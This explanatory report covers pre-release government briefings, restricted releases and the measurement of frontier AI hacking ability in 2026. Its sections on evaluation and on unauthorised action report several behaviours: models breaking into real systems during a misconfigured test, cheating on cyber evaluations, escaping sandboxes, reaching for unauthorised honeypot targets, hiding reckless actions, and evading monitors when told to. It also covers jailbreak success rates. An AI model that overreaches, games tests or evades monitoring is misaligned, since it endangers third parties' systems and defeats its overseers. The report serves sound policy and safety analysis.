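# Government briefings before the release of AI models that can hack, and why a developer may withhold such a model

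## What are a pre-release briefing and a restricted release?

In a pre-release briefing, a developer tells government officials what an unreleased AI model can do, what could go wrong with it, and how and when the company plans to release it. A restricted release gives selected users, but not the public, access to a model. Both became matters of national policy in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it rated as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not plan to offer the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the restricted release, also mentions "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's uses in attack and defence.

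Mythos Preview is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic did not build it specifically for hacking, and attributes its security skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning. A developer that sets out to make a model better at programming may therefore also make it better at hacking.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should not allow. In an invented example, a programmer at a small company writes software around 2010 that hospitals use to send each other X-ray images. Each image arrives with the patient's name, and the program sets aside room for 64 characters to hold it. The programmer forgets to check that the name fits, and this missing check is a vulnerability. Every name fits for the next fifteen years, but anyone who sends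 a "name" of 5,000 characters will overwrite whatever the program keeps in the neighbouring memory and crash the program.

The flaw is called a zero-day while the company doesn't know about it, because the company has had zero days to fix it. No fix exists yet, so even a hospital that installs every update is exposed to the flaw. Real flaws can stay hidden for years. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a 16-year-old line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

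Someone who finds the hospital flaw can use it to crash the program, which is a nuisance. With more work, they can shape the overlong name so that the overflow makes the program run their own instructions on the hospital's server. The shaped name is an exploit, meaning code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability. A serious break-in often needs several exploits in a chain, such as one to get in as an ordinary user and another to gain full control of the machine. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities. One reason is probably that developing exploits has been slow work for experts.

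An honest finder reports the flaw privately to the company, which adds the length check and sends out a patch, the corrected software. The finder keeps the details secret until the patch is out. For flaws that still had no patch in April, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the string, but once the details are public, anyone can repeat the computation and confirm that Anthropic had them in April.

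The hospitals still have to install the patch, which usually takes weeks to months, according to Just Security. The flaw is no longer a zero-day, but every server still has it until the patch is installed. The danger can rise in that time, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program, notice the added check and work out what was missing.

Up to the moment of discovery, attacker and defender do the same work. Both read the code, wonder what an overlong name would do, and try one. The defender often needs a working exploit too, because a company with a long queue of bug reports takes a demonstrated break-in more seriously than a suspicion, and because running the exploit again helps test the patch. Attacker and defender differ in where they send the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, describes such abilities as dual-use. Its director,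 Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that agents that can find zero-days help society when responsible defenders use them and endanger it when criminals or hostile states do (*The AI Security Landscape*).

This overlap makes it hard to let a model help only defenders. A request to look for memory errors in a file of code reads the same whether or not the person asking is authorized to access the system that runs it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic therefore classifies the search for vulnerabilities as ambiguous and reserves "clearly harmful" for requests such as building a chain of exploits.

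Once a flaw is discovered, defenders have more to do than attackers. The company must write a patch and every hospital must install it, while an attacker needs only one hospital that has not. This is why defenders want a head start, meaning time to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model.

### Telling, testing, using and asking permission

A company can tell officials about a model, let them test it, let them use it for their own work, or ask them for permission to release it. News reports tend to describe all four arrangements as "working with the government", although they give officials very different amounts of knowledge and power.

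When a company briefs officials without giving them access to the model, they receive its own account of the test results, planned safeguards and launch date. They learn only what the company has noticed and chosen to share.

Governments can also gather their own evidence by having a government body test the unreleased model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to test major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency. The Trump administration announced further voluntary agreements with several developers on 5 May 2026, according to the consultancy EY. Since June, Anthropic has also promised to hand over the safeguards along with the model, which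 would let testers measure the strength of the filters separately from the model's raw ability.

An agency that uses a model, for example to scan its own software for flaws or help others do so, is closer to a customer. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to ease access to advanced models, where appropriate, for federal agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks. In practice, testing and use overlap. Just Security described several federal agencies trying out Mythos Preview's defensive applications while a presidential directive required them to stop using all Anthropic technology.

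Asking for permission differs from giving a briefing because whoever can grant permission can also refuse it. The same executive order sets up a voluntary scheme and expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Even so, OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June shows how easily a briefing can move towards a request for permission. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch, and that at the government's request it was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Journalists described a stronger government role. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that customers first needed clearance from the US government, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered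 release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relayed a report of case-by-case approval. OpenAI's announcement mentions telling officials who the partners were, but not waiting for officials to approve them. In CNBC's July report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official said that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

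### The release choices, and which of them a developer can reverse

A developer with a finished model can keep it for internal use only, make a restricted release, or make a general release, which is open to any customer with whatever safeguards the developer applies. It can also release the model as an open-weight model, which means publishing the weights (the files of numbers that make up the model) so that anyone can download and run it.

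In a restricted or a general release, customers normally don't get a copy of the model. It runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send it requests and receive answers. Project Glasswing worked this way. It began with eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or through those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By June Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

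A developer can release the same model both publicly and to a restricted group. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 has misuse classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous cyber work. When a classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguard sufficient. Anthropic kept the split in September, when it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

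A developer that controls the computers a model runs on can withdraw access to it after release. Anthropic had to do this on 12 June, three days after launch, when the US government put export controls on both models. The controls barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

Switching off access does not undo what users have already obtained from the model, however. An exploit they already have will work until somebody patches the flaw. Rivals may also have distilled the model by training one of their own on its answers, and Meserole warned that distillation passes on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. People can also get into a restricted model without authorisation, as Just Security says one group did with Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors.

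Publishing a model's weights is the only choice that a developer cannot reverse at all, because it doesn't know where all the copies are and can't cut off users by closing their accounts. Anyone who runs a copy can leave out the classifiers. The copied model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on harmful examples can remove this behavior. Theft would have the same effect as publication, so a developer controls even an internal model only while its files stay secret.

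### The public bodies

The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign networks and protects the U.S. government's national security systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House. According to TechSpot, concerns from this office and one other White House office reportedly led to the request to OpenAI.

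A much smaller body in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that its new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

That British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and publishes some of its findings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organisations on protecting their networks and helps them deal with serious attacks.

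### Main events of 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- 30 April: UK AISI publishes its evaluation of the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
- 5 May: The Trump administration announces CAISI's new agreements on pre-release access.
- 2 June: President Trump issues Executive Order 14409; Anthropic expands Project Glasswing.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners.
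- 12 June: The US government puts export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users.
- 26 June: OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6; the government lets some US organisations have Mythos 5 back.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifts the export controls, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns to the public.
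- 8 July: The press reports government agreement to a broad launch of GPT-5.6, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).
- Mid-July: The White House launches a clearinghouse with industry for software vulnerabilities.
- 3 August: The White House declares its framework for evaluating advanced models complete but keeps it secret, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).
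- 4 August: Sources tell reporters that the framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
- 1 September: Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.
- 29 September: The White House presents another executive order and an accord with AI companies, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.
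- 6 October: Anthropic introduces three tiers of access for security professionals.
- 13 October: The framework is still unpublished, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*.
- 8 November: The Associated Press reports that officials at the US testing centre have had a request to report informally to a White House office.

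## How well can these models hack, and how is that measured?

By late 2026 the strongest models could find unknown flaws in widely used software, write working exploits for many known ones and take over a simulated company network on their own. Their ability to attack a monitored network is much less certain, because the simulations behind the best-known results had no defenders.

Evaluators use several kinds of test, from short puzzles to simulated attacks that would take an expert 20 hours. By spring 2026 the best models scored close to full marks on the easier tests, so two models could get similar scores on those but very different scores on a harder test.

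### Puzzles with a planted flaw

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the evaluator hides a short piece of text (the flag) in a small system with a weakness, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. A computer can grade the answer, and evaluators can give every new model the same challenges, so results can be compared over time. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

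On 30 April UK AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its suite of 95 short tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the expert-level averages as 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about level on these tasks, since GPT-5.5's lead is smaller than the difference between UK AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview.

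Anthropic had already run out of puzzles hard enough to test Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Cybench is a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of them for its system card, the safety report published with a model, and Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten attempts. Evaluators call such a test saturated because a better model could not score higher. Even in a harder test, each puzzle covers only one skill and is guaranteed to have a solution.

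### Known flaws in real software

CyberGym, another public benchmark, uses 1,507 known flaws from real open-source projects. The model gets a rough description of each flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. In the earlier hospital example, the tester would tell the model that the program mishandles patient names, and the model would have to make the program crash.

Mythos Preview managed this for 83 percent of the flaws on the first try, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest earlier model. The gap may be narrower. The research group Epoch AI uses 74 percent for Opus 4.6, following a note in a later Anthropic system card. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also treats CyberGym as more or less saturated, partly because some descriptions are too vague for any model to work from.

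The description makes the task easier because the model no longer has to discover that a flaw exists. The model may also have seen the answer in training, since old flaws and their fixes are public and models learn from public text. An evaluator can't easily tell whether a model worked out the answer or remembered it.

### Flaws that nobody knew about

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) moved most of Anthropic's testing to finding zero-days, because a model cannot remember a flaw that nobody has reported. They put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet, asked Mythos Preview in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and in nearly all cases gave it no further help.

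The oldest flaw the model found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic ran the search on OpenBSD about a thousand times, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Across all the software they tested, Carlini and colleagues counted thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because more than 99 percent of the flaws still had no patch and Anthropic kept the details secret. The company hired security professionals to review reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 percent of 198 reviews and were within one level in 98 percent. This is good evidence that the model was not inventing problems, but Anthropic sends reviewers the most severe findings first, so the 198 reports are probably not typical.

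A count of new flaws is also hard to compare between models, because it depends on how much the tester spends on the search and how thoroughly others have already searched the code. Anthropic did not publish a count for Opus 4.6 on the same software with the same budget.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

Anthropic's best-known comparison uses flaws that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147. Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed them in the next version, and Anthropic turned the old version into a test. It gave Mythos Preview crashes in 50 categories and five tries at each, 250 in all, to write an exploit that would read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control 29 more times. Opus 4.6 had earlier written two working exploits in several hundred attempts.

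The test behind these figures used only the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages, without the browser's sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits what a program can reach) and other surrounding protections. Nearly all the successful runs also relied on the same two flaws. *Firefox 147*, a page of notes on the system card's charts, reports that when Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still made some progress in 85.2 percent of trials but gained full control in only 4.4 percent. With the flaws available, it had gained full control in 72 percent. Opus 4.6 had almost no full successes in the harder version, so Mythos Preview was clearly the better model. But the widely cited figure of 181 mostly reflects how well it exploited two convenient flaws, although a real attacker would also choose the most convenient flaw.

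In another test, which covers far more software, Anthropic runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It grades the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a simple crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused some 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3 and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, all in fully patched programs.

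Outside researchers have since built larger exploit tests. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome. A model earns credit for each of up to 16 steps towards full control, with the normal protections switched on. ExploitGym has 898 known flaws from V8, the Linux operating system and other programs. A model scores only if it takes full control, but the normal protections are off.

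None of these tests shows what happens after the exploit works. An attacker who has broken into one machine usually still has to find the valuable data, get passwords and move to other machines.

### Taking over a whole network

A cyber range is a simulated network of many computers on which the model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. UK AISI built one called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

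Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so UK AISI expects a bigger budget would have raised its score.

It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never really reached the industrial part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack a factory or a power station.

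A month later, UK AISI had results for a newer checkpoint from Anthropic, meaning a later saved version of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI, Project Glasswing partners had been using the stronger checkpoint since 7 April. UK AISI's first published results therefore described a weaker model than the one already in use. A government that tests or hears about an early version before release can likewise underestimate the finished product.

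Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run real network. The model started with access to the network, nobody was trying to stop it, and it was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded from its April test that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Anthropic's system card summarises similar findings from another group of outside testers. In their tests, Mythos Preview was very good at escaping a sandbox through known flaws or careless settings, but it found no new way out of one that was up to date and properly set up.

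### What can distort a score

Token limits make models look weaker in these tests than they are. So do simple test set-ups, because the software around a model can help it considerably.

Other features of the tests make models look stronger. UK AISI found in July that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Developers also usually test without the classifiers and other safeguards in the public product, so the results show what the underlying model can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it.

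Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious testing failure. In four cases, a badly configured test was connected to the open internet and Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

### Was Mythos Preview a break with the past?

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability. Sceptics replied that models had been improving at hacking for years, and that this one continued the trend but got more publicity.

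UK AISI has tried to measure the trend by estimating how long a human expert would need for each of its short tasks, then working out the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trends implied by both estimates.

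UK AISI says it is unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its test suite could hardly settle this, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The suite therefore had no tasks hard enough to show how far above the trend line the model was.

Epoch AI got around this by combining about fifteen benchmarks, including the newer exploit tests, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (margin of error 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The index mostly measures how well models write exploits.

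The sceptics' best evidence was GPT-5.5. In May, Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that UK AISI had found the two models comparable, and that anyone could use GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that UK AISI saw the result as part of a wider pattern and, like Anthropic, attributed it to general progress in AI. Mythos Preview does not look like an exception if a competitor could reach the same level within weeks.

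Epoch AI considers the comparison fair but incomplete. Some of the tests used the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. On others, scores were already so near the maximum that the tests could not have shown a difference. The newer exploit benchmarks did show a difference between the two models.

The evidence that these models can find flaws is weaker than the evidence that they can exploit them, even though disclosures have risen sharply. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations, and found 142 percent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. The June total was about 1,300, roughly three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos (Emberson 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*). Mozilla, which had early access, judged the model to be as good as elite human researchers.

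But Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of free usage into Project Glasswing. Many organisations searched their code much harder than before, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

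Curl, a code library for transferring data, is a more telling case. It is one of the few in which Mythos Preview searched code that maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. However, one heavily checked library can't represent all software, and there may have been little left to find.

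The evidence supports a real jump in exploit writing but doesn't settle how large any jump in finding flaws was. Anthropic's main concern, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an exploit and then join those parts into a complete attack. The model could do much of the expert work that had slowed attackers down. However, its seven-month lead on the trend suggests that comparable models would have arrived by about the end of 2026 anyway.

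### The position in late 2026

Anthropic's later models have improved on Mythos Preview in smaller steps. Mythos 5, which replaced it in June, scored 78 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 69 percent for Mythos Preview and 40 percent for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios from the testing company Irregular, Mythos 5 finished 36.7 percent of runs, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "only modestly above" Mythos Preview.

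A model's skill at identifying flaws can differ from its skill at exploiting them. Claude Opus 5, released in July, was better than Opus 4.8 at identifying flaws, but Anthropic found it substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In September, Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are again one model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at discovering vulnerabilities and less prone to escaping its sandbox in controlled tests (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

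OpenAI made a larger step in September with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop new exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported that in one test on 20 serious vulnerabilities, Astra went beyond the task by finding two zero-days and using them in an exploit chain.

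Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that this does not mean Astra can break into any browser, because the test gives it the known flaw, the patch, the program before and after the fix, debugging tools, and five attempts at each flaw. OpenAI also warned that Astra may have seen some of the older flaws during training. Astra scored 39 percent on a version with flaws from June to August 2026, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The recent flaws may be harder, but the 61-point drop suggests that memory contributed to the perfect score.

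ExploitGym leaves more room for improvement. Astra scored 42.4 percent, Fable 5.1 30.4 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3 percent and Opus 5 22 percent. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that they estimate only about 60 to 70 percent of the flaws in the test allow an attacker to take full control, so a perfect score is impossible. Astra may therefore have exploited around two thirds of the exploitable flaws.

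Irregular also tested Astra on individual challenges and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model's average success rate was 100 percent in network attack, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 percent. Evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, matters against live defenders, and there the score barely improved, from 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52 percent for Astra. Irregular concluded that attackers could use Astra to do meaningful harm to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

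## Why would a developer hold a model back?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking skills, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The company reasoned that these skills would speed up attackers if everyone had access, so it gave the model only to selected partners, and only for cybersecurity work. Before a wider release, Anthropic also needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, according to its announcement, which the software developer Willison quoted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*.

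The case for withholding Mythos Preview rested on defenders needing time and on the safeguards being unfinished, and depended much less on other dangers. Anthropic judged, with "substantial uncertainty", that the risk of a catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release. It rated the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

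### Time for defenders

The usual argument for a restricted release is that it gives defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a period when AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last.

Giving defenders a model first can leave attackers with fewer flaws to exploit. As an invented example, suppose a new model can expose 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders who have the model fix half of the remaining flaws every 45 days. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, attackers get it while all 1,000 flaws are open. If defenders get it 90 days earlier, only 250 are still open when attackers get it.

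But the developer controls only its own release date. If a rival releases an equally capable model after 60 days, attackers can start then, with about 397 flaws still open. Defenders also fix flaws only in software that someone with access to the model examines. If 60 percent of the 1,000 flaws are in software whose makers have the model, those 600 fall to 150 in 90 days. The other 400 stay open, leaving attackers 550 to choose from.

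| Case (all figures invented) | Flaws open when attackers get such a model |
|---|---|
| Immediate general release | 1,000 |
| 90-day head start, every software maker has access | 250 |
| The same plan, but a rival releases an equal model after 60 days | about 397 |
| 90-day head start, access covers 60% of the flaws | 550 |
| Access covers 60% of the flaws, and a rival releases after 60 days | about 638 |

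With 60 percent coverage, waiting another 90 days would close only about 112 more flaws. Covering 90 percent from the start would leave 325 open after the first 90 days, far fewer than doubling the wait would. This is a reason to add partners quickly. Anthropic expected in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. But access can also leak from each extra partner.

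The 45-day halving time is the most optimistic assumption, because it has to cover both writing patches and installing them, which is slow, and an abandoned program may have nobody left to patch it. If halving took 90 days, the same head start would leave 500 flaws open instead of 250. The calculation also assumes a fixed list of flaws, but programmers keep adding new ones and later models find some that earlier models missed.

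A count of open flaws is also a poor measure of harm. An attacker may need only one flaw in the right place, so closing three quarters of the flaws may not prevent three quarters of the break-ins. But the figure of 1,000 may overstate the harm of immediate release. Attackers would need time to turn the flaws into attacks, and every defender would get the model on the same day, including the makers of the software with the 400 flaws that nobody fixes under the restricted plan.

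The strongest objection to the head-start argument is that a restricted release leaves out many defenders, and the head start may last only until a rival catches up. GPT-5.5, which anyone could use with OpenAI's safeguards in place, roughly matched the early version of Mythos Preview within weeks.

Withholding also leaves a lot of power with the developer. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said that a private company now had powerful zero-day exploits for almost every well-known software project. Platformer added that the incentive to steal the model had increased. Anyone who accepts the head-start argument therefore also has to trust the developer not to misuse the exploits and to keep the model's files secure, though neither point shows that a general release would have been safer.

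### Safeguards that are not ready

Defenders would need much less of a head start if the public version of a model reliably refused to help attackers. Anthropic planned to introduce and improve its new safeguards with an upcoming Claude Opus model, which posed less risk than Mythos Preview. On 2 June it still wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of such capabilities. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. The new classifiers must have been nearly finished by 2 June, and Anthropic itself decided when they were good enough.

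People can disagree about whether even good test results are good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about 83 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring in case the model fails to refuse. Still, a developer would want several layers of protection before a release because an attacker who keeps trying may succeed even if the model refuses most attempts.

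Stronger safeguards also block defenders. OpenAI expected the checks on Astra to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and warned that they could interrupt work not obviously connected to security. It also acknowledged that limits on Astra would keep some agencies and businesses from legitimate work on their own vulnerabilities, as Fried reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026).

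No filter will stop every attacker, so a developer could cite unfinished safeguards to justify withholding a model forever. This reason is more convincing when the developer has said in advance how well the safeguards must work before release.

### Mistakes that a developer cannot take back

A developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is has a reason to wait, because it can still release the model later but cannot take back exploits that users have already obtained. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, also takes irreversibility into account. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

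In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing passages of text, because it feared people would use the full version for fake news, spam and impersonation. It then released larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse. By the time the full model came out in November 2019, outside researchers had already published their own replica. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

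Many people now remember GPT-2 as a false alarm. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the model was harmless but found the worry reasonable at the time, because OpenAI did not know how text generated on demand would affect the world. He argued that the danger from Mythos Preview was specific, because anyone with a credit card could have obtained zero-day exploits for "essentially all the software on Earth". This claim goes further than the published tests support, but Anthropic had working exploits as evidence in 2026, while OpenAI had no comparable evidence about GPT-2 in 2019.

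GPT-2 is weak evidence about whether delay works, since a harmless model would have caused no trouble under any release plan. The replica is more relevant to the present cases because it shows that a developer can lose control of the timetable even when it withholds the original.

Withholding a model can also cause irreversible harm. If criminals break into a hospital through a flaw that the model would have found, releasing the model later doesn't help the patients. Irreversibility is a much stronger argument against publishing a model's weights than against selling access, because the developer can suspend access.

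### A model that acts without authorisation

Even if no attacker misuses it, a model that is good at hacking can break into systems without being told to, usually because a break-in looks like a quick way to finish its task.

Anthropic's system card, quoted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, describes rare cases in which Mythos Preview took reckless and excessive measures to complete a difficult task. Earlier versions of the model sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so. Anthropic still considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, meaning the one that behaved most as its makers intended. A better-aligned model can still pose more risk. If it misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but each failure does ten times the damage, the expected damage is five times as high.

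For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting employees use an early version of the model widely. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. The model passed, and this wider use began on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement.

OpenAI requires protection against both misuse and unauthorised action for models at Astra's level. It built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security systems that the model was not authorised to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors,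 it sometimes did.

This reason supports careful development more than it supports a restricted release. Keeping a model from the public does not contain it while the developer's own staff are running it. For example, OpenAI models broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

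### Liability, regulation and copying

A developer may also want to protect itself. If criminals used a new public model in a serious attack, victims might sue the company and officials might restrict its products. The fear of regulation is reasonable, since the US government put export controls on Fable 5 only three days after its launch. Rivals could also distil a public model, and a developer can watch for this more easily among a few dozen known partners than among millions of customers.

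A company's own safety policy can add to the legal pressure to hold a model back. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that ignores a threshold in its own framework may now face a penalty.

Anthropic did not give liability, regulation or copying as a reason for withholding Mythos Preview, and outsiders can only guess how much they mattered. These worries apply to almost every powerful model, so they do not explain why Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 to the public and withheld its successor, unless the successor's hacking skills made the legal and political risk much larger. In that case, the commercial reasons depend on the same danger as the reason Anthropic gave publicly.

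### What the companies' own rules require

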